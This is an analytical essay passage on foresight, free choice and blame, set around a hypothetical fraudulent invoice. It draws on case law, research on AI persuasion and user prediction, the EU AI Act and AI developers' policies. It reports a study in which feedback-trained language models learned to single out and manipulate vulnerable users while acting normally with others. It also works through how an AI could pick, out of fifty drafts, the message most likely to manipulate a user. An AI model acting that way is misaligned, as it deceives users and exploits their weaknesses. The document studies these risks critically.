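R v Kennedy (No 2) shows how little foresight can matter to causation in the criminal law. Kennedy prepared a syringe for Bosque, who had asked for something to help him sleep, so there was hardly any doubt that Bosque would inject himself. According to Bosque's room-mate, Kennedy even warned him to take care not to go to sleep permanently. The House of Lords was asked when a person who supplies a drug is guilty of manslaughter if the user freely takes it and dies. It answered, "In the case of a fully-informed and responsible adult,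 never."

An earlier House of Lords decision supported the opposite conclusion. In that 1998 case, a stranger opened the unlocked tap on the Empress Car Company's diesel tank, and the fuel ran into a river. The Lords held that the company had caused the pollution, because vandalism of that kind is an ordinary fact of life. The judges in Kennedy said that this decision had never been meant to set a general rule of causation for criminal law.

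Likelihood matters more in the law of negligence. In Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co (1970), seven boys from a borstal, an institution for young offenders, were on a working trip to an island when they took a yacht and damaged another one nearby. The damaged yacht's owners said that the three officers in charge had gone to bed and left the boys unsupervised. Nobody had made the boys take the yacht, but the House of Lords held that the Home Office could owe the owners a duty of care. Lord Reid said that a human act of this kind would break the chain of causation unless it was at least "something very likely to happen", and that a mere foreseeable possibility wasn't enough.

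A forecast like the adviser's therefore matters here in a way that it doesn't in Kennedy. The more certain the officers could be that the boys would take a boat, the harder it was for the Home Office to blame the damage on the boys alone. It would be strange to conclude that the boys took it involuntarily, because their choice was what the officers should have guarded against.

In Reeves v Commissioner of Police (1999), the House of Lords made the same point about an adult whose own act killed him. Martin Lynch took his life in a police cell. The police knew he might try to, but a doctor who had examined him found no sign of mental illness. The Lords accepted that his act was deliberate and still held the police liable, because their duty was to prevent that very act. They halved the damages because Lynch shared responsibility for his death. The judges could blame the police without deciding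 that Lynch was unfree.

The duty in these two cases came from custody, and the adviser had no custody of Mara. But he encouraged the act, which the borstal officers never did. As Williams said of accomplices, the criminal law can punish encouragement without claiming that he caused her to approve. His forecast could help a prosecutor prove what he intended. In R v Jogee (2016), the UK Supreme Court held that foreseeing another person's crime isn't the same as intending to assist or encourage it, but that a jury can treat foresight as evidence of intention.

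Foresight can even be part of the offence. Under section 45 of the Serious Crime Act 2007, someone in England can be guilty of encouraging a crime he believes will be committed, even if he doesn't want it to be. Suppose the adviser didn't care whether the merchant got paid, but passed on the news believing it would encourage Mara to approve the invoice. His 99% forecast would be strong evidence against him. It would give Mara no defence, because the offence doesn't rest on the assumption that the person encouraged acts involuntarily. Murray and Lombrozo found that ordinary people also hold foresight against the influencer without excusing the target because of it.

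### Entrapment and readiness to comply

In one area of law, a defendant can escape conviction because of how someone else got him to commit the crime. In the United States, he can plead entrapment if government agents induced the crime and he wasn't already disposed to commit it. Readiness to comply counts against him, because it suggests that the agents only gave him an opportunity.

In Sherman v United States (1958), a government informer met Sherman at a doctor's office where both were apparently being treated for addiction. The informer said his treatment wasn't working and asked Sherman to find him drugs. Sherman avoided the subject at first, but gave in after repeated appeals to his sympathy. The Supreme Court threw out his conviction. Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that courts must distinguish between "the trap for the unwary innocent and the trap for the unwary criminal". Sherman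 had two old drug convictions, but the Court didn't think they showed he was ready to sell when the informer approached him.

Jacobson v United States (1992) concerned a Nebraska farmer who had bought magazines with pictures of naked boys when this was legal. After the law changed, two government agencies wrote to him for 26 months, posing as five organisations and a pen pal. He eventually ordered illegal child pornography from a catalogue they sent him. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction by five votes to four, because the government had not proved that he was disposed to break the law before its agents first approached him. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor objected in dissent that the agents had offered him illegal material only twice, and that he had ordered it both times.

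The majority and O'Connor were both trying to work out whether the man was already disposed to commit the crime, and his response to the agents' final offer couldn't settle that. It is similarly difficult to tell the willing Mara from the reluctant one, but courts need a slightly different comparison from the one that measures a message's effect. Suppose a drug dealer sells to anyone who asks but never looks for customers. An undercover officer's request might raise the chance of a sale from almost nothing to 99%, yet the dealer wasn't entrapped, because any other customer's request would have had the same effect. To judge predisposition, a court has to compare a person's response to what the agents did with their likely response to an ordinary opportunity.

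A reliable forecast could therefore help either the prosecution or the defence. If the informer had been sure that Sherman would sell to him at the first request, his certainty would have been evidence of predisposition. If he had been sure only that Sherman would give in after several appeals to his sympathy, it would have supported the defence. Neither forecast would show that Sherman acted involuntarily. The majority acquits entrapped defendants because, in its view, Congress can't have meant its laws to punish otherwise innocent people whom the government had lured into crime.

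Justice Felix Frankfurter agreed that Sherman should go free, but thought the Court should have asked whether the police had behaved acceptably, whatever the defendant's character. English law is closer to his view. It has no defence of entrapment, but since R v Looseley (2001) judges have been able to stop a prosecution when the police did more than offer an ordinary opportunity to commit the crime.

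Mara couldn't plead entrapment in an American court, because her adviser doesn't work for the government. If he had been an undercover agent, the prosecution might have offered his 99% forecast as proof that she was ready to commit fraud. Her lawyer's best reply would be to ask how sure the agent had been that she would approve the invoice if he had asked her without mentioning the merchant's staff.

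## How well AI systems predict and change individual choices

The adviser's 99% and the 0.97 effect of his message on the reluctant Mara are both invented figures. Researchers have tested how well AI systems can predict an individual's choices and how much they can change them, mostly in separate experiments. The systems are much worse than the adviser at both, though they already persuade people better than skilled humans do in text conversations.

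### Forecasting a group and forecasting one person

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, argue that much of the reported accuracy of AI simulations of people comes from guessing the average answer to each question. Suppose a thousand people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and most answers are close to the average of 70. If you guessed 70 for everyone, you would seldom be far wrong, but you still wouldn't know how any of them differs from the rest.

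Researchers often call these simulations digital twins. They give a language model a description of a real person, such as her answers to earlier surveys, and ask it to answer new questions as she would. The description is a simple user model, meaning an AI system's representation of one person.

For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk with 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions. They then gave a language model each person's transcript and had it predict that person's answers to 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a standard survey of American attitudes. The model picked the person's own answer 68.85% of the time, compared with 27% for random guessing. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time. The study's headline figure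 of 85% is the model's score divided by the participants' own, not the share of answers the model predicted correctly. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) gives updated figures of 83% for interviews alone and 86% for interviews combined with survey answers, compared with 74% for a model that knows only a person's demographic details.

When participants were asked the same questions two weeks later, they answered nearly one in five differently, so 99% accuracy is an unrealistic target for predicting answers to questions like these.

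Park and colleagues also ran five psychology experiments on both the real people and the simulated ones. Effect sizes in the two groups had a correlation of 0.98, but one experiment had an effect more than ten times as large as any of the others, and a single extreme case can produce a high correlation. The effects were larger on the simulated people in all five experiments, and in one they were nine times as large. Someone who tested persuasive messages on these simulations could badly overestimate their effect on real people.

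A team based mainly at Columbia University then ran a much broader test, reported in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). The team recruited 1,784 people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. These people and their digital twins answered the same questions in 19 new studies. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share an article or apply for a job.

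| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographic details only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale, so even the twins given the most information were off by a quarter of the scale on average. Giving the model more than 500 of a person's answers improved accuracy by only 0.014 compared with giving it no information about the person. In an earlier test, the same twins were 88% as accurate as people's own repeated answers, but that test did not include a model given only demographic details.

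The correlation shows whether people who gave higher answers to a question had twins that also gave higher answers. The extra data improved this correlation more than it improved the accuracy of individual guesses. Peng and colleagues imagine two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that knows only their demographics might guess 3 for both, while one that knows more might guess 3 and 5. The second model ranks them correctly, but each guess is still off by one point. But a correlation of about 0.2 is weak, and someone who relied on it to influence people would often be wrong about which of two people was more likely to agree.

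### Whether people are too changeable to predict

Ahn and colleagues found that most of what a digital twin model missed about how people differed was stable over time, rather than randomness in their answers. They used data from 2,058 people who had answered some of the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and subtracted the average answer to each question to isolate how people differed from the average. About 61% of the variance in these differences was stable between the two occasions, but the model's predictions accounted for only about 5%.

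Nearly all of this lasting variation was specific to particular questions. Mara might be strict with every supplier except one old friend, and describing her as loyal or lenient wouldn't reveal the exception. The model recovered about a tenth of such question-specific differences, while people's earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%. The adviser has an advantage here because he has worked with Mara for years and may have seen how she treats this merchant. An AI system with years of data on her invoice approvals might have the same advantage. The twins lacked it because they had to predict a person's answer to one question from that person's answers to others.

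The twins also seem to have used their data poorly. Ahn and colleagues fitted a standard statistical model to the same records and also trained it on other participants' answers to each question. It accounted for about 15% of the variance, three times as much as the language model, which hadn't seen those answers. In the Columbia data, newer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than the older GPT-4.1. Training models further on human answers made them worse at capturing question-specific differences. In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, the average of other people's answers was a more accurate prediction than the twin's answer.

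Other recent tests had similar results. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, simulated members of a Dutch survey panel using their answers up to 2022, then tested the simulations against their later answers. The simulations helped match the spread of answers across the group but were still limited at predicting individuals. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found much the same with personality questionnaires, although in a few cases GPT-4's answers reflected some traits specific to the individual.

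### Predicting repeated choices

People have little at stake when they answer a survey, so their answers may be a poor guide to how well AI can predict decisions. Centaur, a model that Marcel Binz and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, predicts what people choose in psychology experiments. *Not Even Wrong*, a critical comment on the model by Pirolli (2025), reports that Centaur's training data covered about 60,000 people making more than 10 million choices in 160 tasks. Centaur outperformed the best specialised models, each designed for a single task.

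Centaur's forecasts are still far from certain. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reports that it scored 0.51 on the two-step task, in which people repeatedly choose between two options and learn which ones lead to rewards. The score is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability Centaur gave to the option the person then chose. Perfect forecasts would score 0, and always giving each option a probability of 50% would score about 0.69. A forecaster who gave the chosen option a probability of 60% each time would match Centaur's score. One who was 99% sure every time, and right 99 times in 100, would score about 0.06.

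Choices in such tasks are hard to predict partly because people have a reason to try different options, whereas Mara has no such reason to vary her answer. The score also doesn't show that Centaur would do as well in a new situation. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested it on a card-sorting task outside its training data, and a model designed for that task predicted people's choices better.

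An AI system can still predict a choice with 99% confidence when almost everyone would choose the same way. If 99% of people take a glass of water when they are thirsty, that figure alone justifies 99% confidence that you will too. The adviser's forecast is more impressive because many bookkeepers would refuse to pay a false invoice, and he is sure that Mara will pay it. That kind of forecast depends on knowing how she differs from other people, which is what the twins were worst at.

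### How much a conversation with an AI changes

Most persuasion experiments measure opinions. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports on 76,977 British adults who rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with one of 19 language models. When the models had no personal data, participants moved an average of 8.5 points further towards the assigned view than a control group that received no persuasion.

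These points are ratings of agreement, not probabilities. Someone who moves from 30 to 38.5 still disagrees, so the result doesn't show how many people would now act differently.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the best models were more persuasive than every kind of human persuader they faced. The researchers recruited elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues and paid them to prepare. The debaters shifted people's views by 8.3 points and the AI by about 14. Among people who initially opposed the view they were assigned, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking to a human. More than half of the opponents still didn't support the view after talking to the AI. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, an initial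 AI effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9.

The AI's advantage came mainly from how much it could say. It made about 37 factual claims in a typical conversation, and when the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it did no better than debaters they had coached. A system can persuade this way without knowing anything about the person. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, so the AI's success doesn't show that people were simply responding to good evidence.

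Experiments with voters have found smaller shifts. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* describes a study in which 2,306 Americans talked to a chatbot before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, about four times the effect of video advertisements in earlier elections. Harris supporters moved a little over two points towards Trump, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?*, and the effects were larger in Canada and Poland. Chen, Kalla and Le tested seven newer models on 19,145 people in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) and found that these models also outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

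The experiments closest to Mara's case, reported in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), tested whether AI models could persuade people in Britain to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Compared with a conversation about something else, the persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other. These are effects in the same sense as the adviser's, but averaged over many people. The most successful of the eight strategies had an effect of 23.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the adviser's effect on the reluctant Mara.

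The conversations that changed opinions most were different from those that produced the most signatures. Opinions shifted mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the increase in signing came mainly from people who already supported it. Many of the extra signatures therefore came from people who agreed with the cause but wouldn't have signed without prompting. Signing a petition is also a small commitment, so these results are weak evidence about whether an AI could get someone to approve a fraudulent payment.

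### What personal data adds

The adviser chose his message because he knew Mara, but personal data added little to AI persuasion in the *Science* experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. They tried several ways of using it, including giving models people's initial opinions and their reasons for them, and training models on these together with facts such as age and party affiliation. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to the 8.5-point effect, an increase of about 5%, and no method added more than one point in any of the studies. If knowledge of the target were the main source of an AI system's influence, messages tailored to one person should have done much better than good messages written for anyone.

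A well-known experiment seemed to show a much larger benefit. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate either GPT-4 or another person, and gave some opponents six facts about the participant, such as age, education and politics. When GPT-4 had these facts, it was more persuasive than human opponents in 64.4% of the comparisons that weren't ties. They also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the facts than without them.

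That second result came from a calculation error. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported in a September *Author Correction* that the difference wasn't statistically significant (*P* = 0.07). Their best estimate is that personal data raised the odds of greater agreement with GPT-4 by 48.7%, but the uncertainty ranges from a fall of 2.9% to a rise of 127.6%. The experiment is therefore consistent with no effect, a large effect, or the small benefit that the much larger *Science* study measured precisely.

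Researchers also mean different things by personalisation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts the small effects of personalisation in some experiments with a 2024 study in which messages tailored to psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that such conflicts may arise because some studies tailor messages using people's initial opinions and others use demographics. Results also depend on the generic message used for comparison. A tailored message can easily beat a weak one, but *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that large studies found little benefit over strong generic prompts.

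Tailoring can also backfire. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals for donations beat generic ones in one of two studies, and appeals tailored to the wrong type of person did worse than generic ones. This may help explain the small average benefit. If AI systems predict individuals only as accurately as the digital-twin studies suggest, they will tailor some messages wrongly, and the losses from those could cancel much of the gain from the rest.

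But the models in the *Science* and GPT-4 experiments were given at most a short account of each person's opinion and a few demographic facts. The adviser has known Mara for years, and a chatbot that stores a user's conversations could eventually have a far more detailed record. The experiments didn't measure what such a record would add.

### From an average effect to one person

Even a precise estimate of a message's average effect doesn't show how strongly it affects any particular person. For example, two groups of 100 people could each have 30 who would sign a petition anyway and 50 who would sign after talking to an AI. The conversation could affect everyone equally in the first group but some people more than others in the second.

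| People | Chance of signing without the conversation | Chance with it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group: all 100 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Second group: 30 who would sign anyway | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second group: 20 who sign only if asked | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second group: 50 who never sign | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An experiment would find an average effect of about 0.20 in both groups. In the first, the AI can't be sure how anyone will respond. In the second, it has complete power over 20 people and none over the other 80. The petition results could come from either kind of group or something in between. Comparing supporters with non-supporters narrows the possibilities, but nobody can observe the same person's response both with and without the conversation.

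If the second group is closer to the truth, an influencer would gain a lot by finding the 20. A 2024 experiment suggests that an AI system could learn to do something similar without anyone intending it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models to get positive feedback from users simulated by other language models. Even when only 2% of these users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. Because the users were simulated, the experiment doesn't show how easily a system could pick out vulnerable people in real life.

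In the *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested a related kind of training on real people. They trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Choosing replies this way added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of two openly available models, but only about 0.6 points to the effect of the more advanced models. Letting the predictor use personal data made little further difference on average.

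That average could hide a serious problem for a few people. A benefit of 0.43 points from personalisation could mean that everyone moved slightly further, or that 2% of people moved about 21 points further and nobody else was affected. The difference matters to anyone worried about vulnerable users.

Researchers could test more directly whether an AI system can have the adviser's kind of knowledge. The system would forecast each person's probability of complying with a request and of doing the same thing unprompted. The researchers would then select everyone with forecasts close to the reluctant Mara's, 0.99 and 0.02, and send the request to a random half of them. If nearly everyone who received it complied, and hardly anyone in the other half did the same thing unprompted, the system could reliably find people whose choices depended on its message. None of the experiments described here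 included this test. They show that AI systems can change what a substantial minority of people do, but not that a system can identify those people in advance.

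## What follows for an AI with a detailed model of its user

An AI system may not need a strong message to influence someone if it can compare many weak ones. Mara's adviser chose from the few things he could think of. A system with a model of her built from years of her emails and approvals could draft 50 messages, estimate her response to each, and send only the one most likely to succeed.

### One message out of fifty

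Suppose each of the 50 messages has a 10% chance of working on Mara, meaning that she would approve the invoice if she read it and would otherwise refuse. Suppose also that these chances are independent, and that the system can tell from its user model which messages would work. (All these figures are invented.) The probability that none of the messages would work is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, so the system finds at least one that works with probability

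1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.995.

Someone who picked a message at random would get Mara's approval only 10 times in 100. If researchers tested the messages on randomly chosen bookkeepers who were like Mara in this respect, they would find that each message had an effect of ten percentage points. They could easily miss how much power the whole collection gives a system that knows which message to send to whom.

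The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Some bookkeepers would refuse no matter what anybody wrote. If half the people who look like Mara to the system would always refuse, and each message has a 20% chance of working on the others, the average chance is still 10%. But selection can't raise the chance of approval above 50%.

The user model may also be poor, as the digital-twin experiments suggest. Suppose 10% of messages would work, and the model's test passes 80% of those and 10% of the rest. Then 8% of all messages would pass and work, while 9% would pass and not work, so a message that passes has about a 47% chance of working (0.08/0.17).

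| What the system sends | Chance of approval |
|---|---|
| One message at random | 10% |
| One message chosen with a perfect user model | 99.5% |
| The same, if half the people like Mara would always refuse | 50% |
| One message that passes the imperfect test | 47% |
| Up to five messages that pass, stopping if she approves | 95% |

The last row shows that persistence can make up for poor prediction. A system with no user model could send the 50 messages one after another and also succeed 99.5% of the time, as long as refusing didn't make Mara more stubborn. But she would receive about ten messages on average, and would surely notice that someone was trying to influence her. A system with a perfect user model would send her only one message, and she would never learn about the other 49.

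Real systems have gained much less from selection, as Hackenburg and colleagues found with the chatbot that chose among its own drafts. Perhaps the drafts tended to succeed or fail together, or the system couldn't predict which would work.

### Whether selection makes the response less free

Suppose the system sends Mara the message about the merchant's staff because it ranked best of 50 messages, and she approves the invoice. Is she less free than if she had overheard the same news by chance?

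One answer is that she isn't, because the 49 unsent drafts play no part in her thinking. People also routinely choose their words to suit the listener. A doctor may consider several true explanations of an operation and choose the one this patient is most likely to understand, which, if anything, improves the patient's consent.

The other answer is that she is less free, because the system's message is aimed at her, unlike a chance remark. Approving the invoice is a mistake whichever message leads to it. Mara's judgement would protect her from about 45 of the 50 messages, so if she came across one by chance, she would make the right decision 90 times in 100. A system that selects perfectly would pick a message that misleads her whenever there was one, so she would make the right decision only about once in 200 times, even though her judgement was as good as before.

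This second answer describes a real loss, but it doesn't show that Mara had less control over her decision. A chess player may lose because her opponent has studied her old games and steered her into the one opening she plays badly. She is much easier to beat, but she still chooses every move as freely as she would against a stranger. Similarly, Mara can be to blame for approving the invoice even though the system has taken away some of what Garnett calls social autonomy.

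A system could also use the same user model to skip the message and pay the invoice on Mara's behalf. *The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025) discusses AI assistants that anticipate what users will do and so "intercept" their initiatives. It quotes a proposal that assistants should avoid actions that would surprise the user. That rule wouldn't protect Mara if she knows herself well enough to expect that she would have paid. But she would have made no choice, free or unfree, and it would be unfair to blame her for a decision the system only predicted.

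### Questions to ask about such a system

The differences between the adviser and an honest friend suggest four things to ask about an AI system with a user model.

1. Does it search for good reasons or for weaknesses?
2. Would its influence survive being disclosed?
3. Would the user still refuse if she had good reason to?
4. Does the system let a refusal stand, or does it try again?

An AI health coach tries to get Omar, who has high blood pressure, to walk every day. A shop's AI sales assistant tries to sell a customer an extended warranty on a washing machine. An AI accounting assistant tries to get Mara to approve the false invoice.

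The health coach might find that Omar goes out when it reminds him of a hiking trip he has planned with his daughter, or when it makes him ashamed of his weight. The sales assistant might explain what repairs usually cost, or wait until late at night, when the customer is tired and buys more. The accounting assistant can find true and moving things to write about the merchant's staff, but it can't find a good reason to pay for timber that never arrived.

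However, a system designed only to maximise compliance ranks messages by their predicted effect, whether they offer reasons or exploit weaknesses. It gives a message about the hiking trip no preference over one that shames Omar. Even if the coach has sent him only good reasons for a month, it may send the shaming message as soon as that one ranks highest. To rule this out, we would need to know that its designers exclude such messages before the ranking.

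To fully disclose its influence, the system would have to admit that it had compared 50 messages and chosen this one because of what its user model predicted. Omar would probably still want to be fit for the hiking trip, while the customer might close the page if she learned that the assistant had waited until she was tired. But some harmless influence stops working once it is disclosed. Suppose the coach suggests a ten-minute walk because it predicts that Omar will keep going for forty minutes once he is outside. He might stay on the sofa if it told him this, but if he took the walk, he would be glad afterwards that it hadn't. Disclosure also wouldn't stop a bribe from working, because the person who takes it already knows what it is for, as Mara would if the accounting assistant offered her a share of the money.

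We can test whether users could still refuse by changing their reasons. For example, Omar sprains his ankle, the customer learns that the machine already has a five-year guarantee, and Mara hears about her colleague's pension. If Omar limps out anyway to keep up a 200-day streak in the app, the coach has too much influence over him. A user model makes this easier to check, because researchers can add the new fact and see whether the predicted response changes, without experimenting on anyone. But the prediction could be wrong, and a system that can work out which facts would stop a user can also withhold them. If news of the pension would have stopped Mara, she was in control of her decision, but that doesn't make it acceptable to ask her to commit fraud.

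Whether the system lets a refusal stand matters most when its predictions are poor. In the table, allowing five attempts instead of one raised the chance of approval from 47% to 95%. A sales assistant that accepts the customer's first "no" gives up most of that advantage. A health coach that did the same might fail Omar, who may have installed it because he wanted something to nag him. An accounting assistant that asks Mara only once has still asked her to approve a false invoice. It is also hard to learn much about the most accurate systems from how they respond to refusals, because they get so few. One that selects perfectly among 50 messages would be refused about once in 200 attempts.

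### Whether existing rules turn on predictability

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains the conditions in the European Commission's guidelines, all of which must hold for the ban to apply. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or effect of distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The Act also requires that the distortion leads someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. According to the Act's *Recital 29*, the harm can be financial.

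None of these conditions depends on how predictable the person is. A company could predict a user's response perfectly without using a banned technique, and a deception that rarely works could still break the law when it does. One condition is that the technique leads the person to a decision they would not otherwise have made, which would be much harder to satisfy with the willing Mara than with the reluctant one. A forecast could still be evidence of what the company was trying to achieve or how likely it knew the harm to be.

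It is less clear whether choosing among 50 true messages counts as a manipulative technique if each would be unobjectionable coming from a stranger. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, states in *Prohibited practices* that authorities have to assess each case individually and that the Commission's guidelines are not binding. About a year after the ban took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum reported in another article in its series that no authority had announced any enforcement of Article 5.

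Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, if they distort behaviour in a way that is likely to cause significant harm. A user model could reveal many weaknesses outside these categories, such as being tired at night or finding it hard to refuse old friends. The two bans that lawmakers added to Article 5 in 2026 concern a different problem, AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

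Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models defines manipulation as influencing people by illegitimate means that "bypass their rational agency". Claude may appeal to someone's emotions if the appeal is accurate and relevant, but may not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. This is much like the difference between Omar's hiking trip and his shame. The constitution also includes a version of the disclosure test. It is a warning sign if Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it is trying to influence them, or expects that they would be upset to find out. This seems a better test for the health coach than asking whether its influence on Omar would still work if he knew about it, because he probably wouldn't be upset to learn why it had suggested only ten minutes.

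OpenAI (2025) has similar rules in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. A model must never steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", whether by psychological manipulation, by concealing relevant facts or by selective emphasis. This rule doesn't clearly cover the sales assistant, whose agenda is the shop's. But OpenAI also promises not to let anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation, which could cover a shop that exploits tired customers.

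OpenAI's rule against political manipulation comes closest to dealing with an AI's model of its user. It forbids OpenAI's models to produce content designed to manipulate the political views of a particular person or demographic group, such as a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities. In one example, a 41-year-old father of two asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. The model may give him general arguments and information relevant to his interests, but not persuasion tailored to him, because otherwise people could get a message aimed at someone else by pretending to be that person.

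Even this rule depends on whether a message is tailored to a person, not on how predictable the response is. A letter written to exploit the neighbour's insecurities breaks the rule even if it has almost no chance of working, while a speech written for a broad audience doesn't, even if it is sure to persuade him. The rule is harder to apply when a system writes 50 speeches for the general public and uses its model of the neighbour to choose which one to send him. No speech mentions anything about him, but the choice depends on his characteristics. OpenAI allows political content for a broad audience only if it doesn't exploit a particular person's characteristics for manipulative purposes, so whether this is allowed may depend on why the user model led the system to choose that speech.

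OpenAI updated the Model Spec on 18 August 2026, but none of the changes described in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) concerns manipulation.

### Whether the system can cite the user's free choice

Suppose Mara asks an AI system to fill in the payment form for the false invoice. The system predicts with 99% confidence that she will submit the form, and fills it in. When the auditor objects, can the company that runs the system reply that she chose freely?

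There is a good case that an AI can predict its user's response reliably and still only facilitate the harm that follows. Anthropic treats facilitated harm as less serious than direct harm. In its example, a locksmith who breaks into a house is more to blame than one who teaches a lockpicking class to someone who then breaks in. Being sure of what Mara will do doesn't make her unfree, so the harm still comes about through her free action, and the system's part in it should count as facilitation. The House of Lords reasoned in much the same way about Kennedy and the syringe.

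The opposing argument is that the teacher presumably didn't know one of his students was planning a burglary. If he had known that she would break into a neighbour's house that night and had taught her anyway, she would have acted just as freely, but he would have had much less of an excuse. This suggests that we excuse people who help wrongdoers partly because they usually can't foresee the wrong.

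Some of Anthropic's other guidance supports this. If a user gets Claude's help by lying about the purpose, part of the responsibility for any harm shifts to the user. But a system that detects the lie through its user model can't use deception as an excuse. Claude should also explain how to whittle a knife, unless the user says he wants it to kill his sister. Stating that plan changes what Claude should do without making the user any less free.

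The two sides are closer than they seem, because both Mara and the system can be blamed. Anthropic only ranks the harms and allows that the teacher may also have done wrong. So the company can truthfully say that Mara chose freely, which is a good reason to blame her but doesn't explain why the system went ahead after predicting her response with near certainty.

The reply is weaker still if Mara never asked for help. Anthropic holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does on its own initiative than for what users ask it to do. Mara was going to refuse the invoice until the system compared 50 messages and sent her the one that would get her to approve it, so the system wasn't helping with a plan she already had.

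### Reasons to hold back from a free user

Because many people send Claude similar messages, Anthropic suggests that it imagine 1,000 different users sending the same one and ask which response would be best for all of them. Suppose one user would use the answer to harm someone and the other 999 would benefit. On a simple count, answering does more harm than good only if that one harm outweighs the 999 benefits combined. Now suppose a user model shows that 990 out of 1,000 users like this one would do harm. Answering is then worse than refusing if each harm is more than 1/99 as large as each benefit.

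The calculation doesn't depend on whether the 990 people act freely, because the victim of a fraud loses the same amount of money either way. Predicting a user's response can therefore give the system a reason to hold back without making the user unfree, just as the officers on the island had a reason to watch boys who might freely take a yacht.

The strength of this reason depends on the message's effect and on how sure the system is. Staying silent would prevent hardly any wrongful approvals by the willing Mara, but nearly all of those by the reluctant Mara. There can also be a reason not to help that is unrelated to preventing harm. If a user asks for the volume of a sphere and explains that he is building a bomb, OpenAI wants its model to refuse, even though the formula is in any school textbook. OpenAI's stated reason is that helping would implicitly endorse what he is doing.

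But a system that refuses people because of forecasts will often refuse those who would have done nothing wrong, particularly when misuse is rare. Suppose one user in 1,000 would misuse an answer, and a user model flags 99% of these people but also 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, it flags 99 of the 100 who would misuse the answer and 999 of the 99,900 who would not, so about 91% of the people it flags are innocent. Like the job applicant in Véliz's example, they would have no chance to prove the forecast wrong.

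OpenAI reduces this problem by telling its models to refuse when a user shows illicit intent, and otherwise usually to assume good intentions. Anthropic gives Claude more room to rely on a forecast, because it asks Claude to weigh how likely an action is to lead to harm. Anthropic also says some tasks are acceptable even if most people requesting them mean harm, because the possible harm is small or the benefit to the other users is large.

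The harm a mistake does also depends on what the system withholds. If it refuses to tell people which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, many innocent people lose information they asked for and may need. If it decides not to send Mara a message chosen to get a false invoice past her, she loses very little, even if the forecast was wrong and she would have refused to pay. So a forecast that is much too unreliable to justify refusing someone's request may still be a good enough reason not to try to persuade them. The system could still tell Mara that the merchant can't pay his staff, remind her that the timber never arrived, and suggest that she lend him some of her own money.
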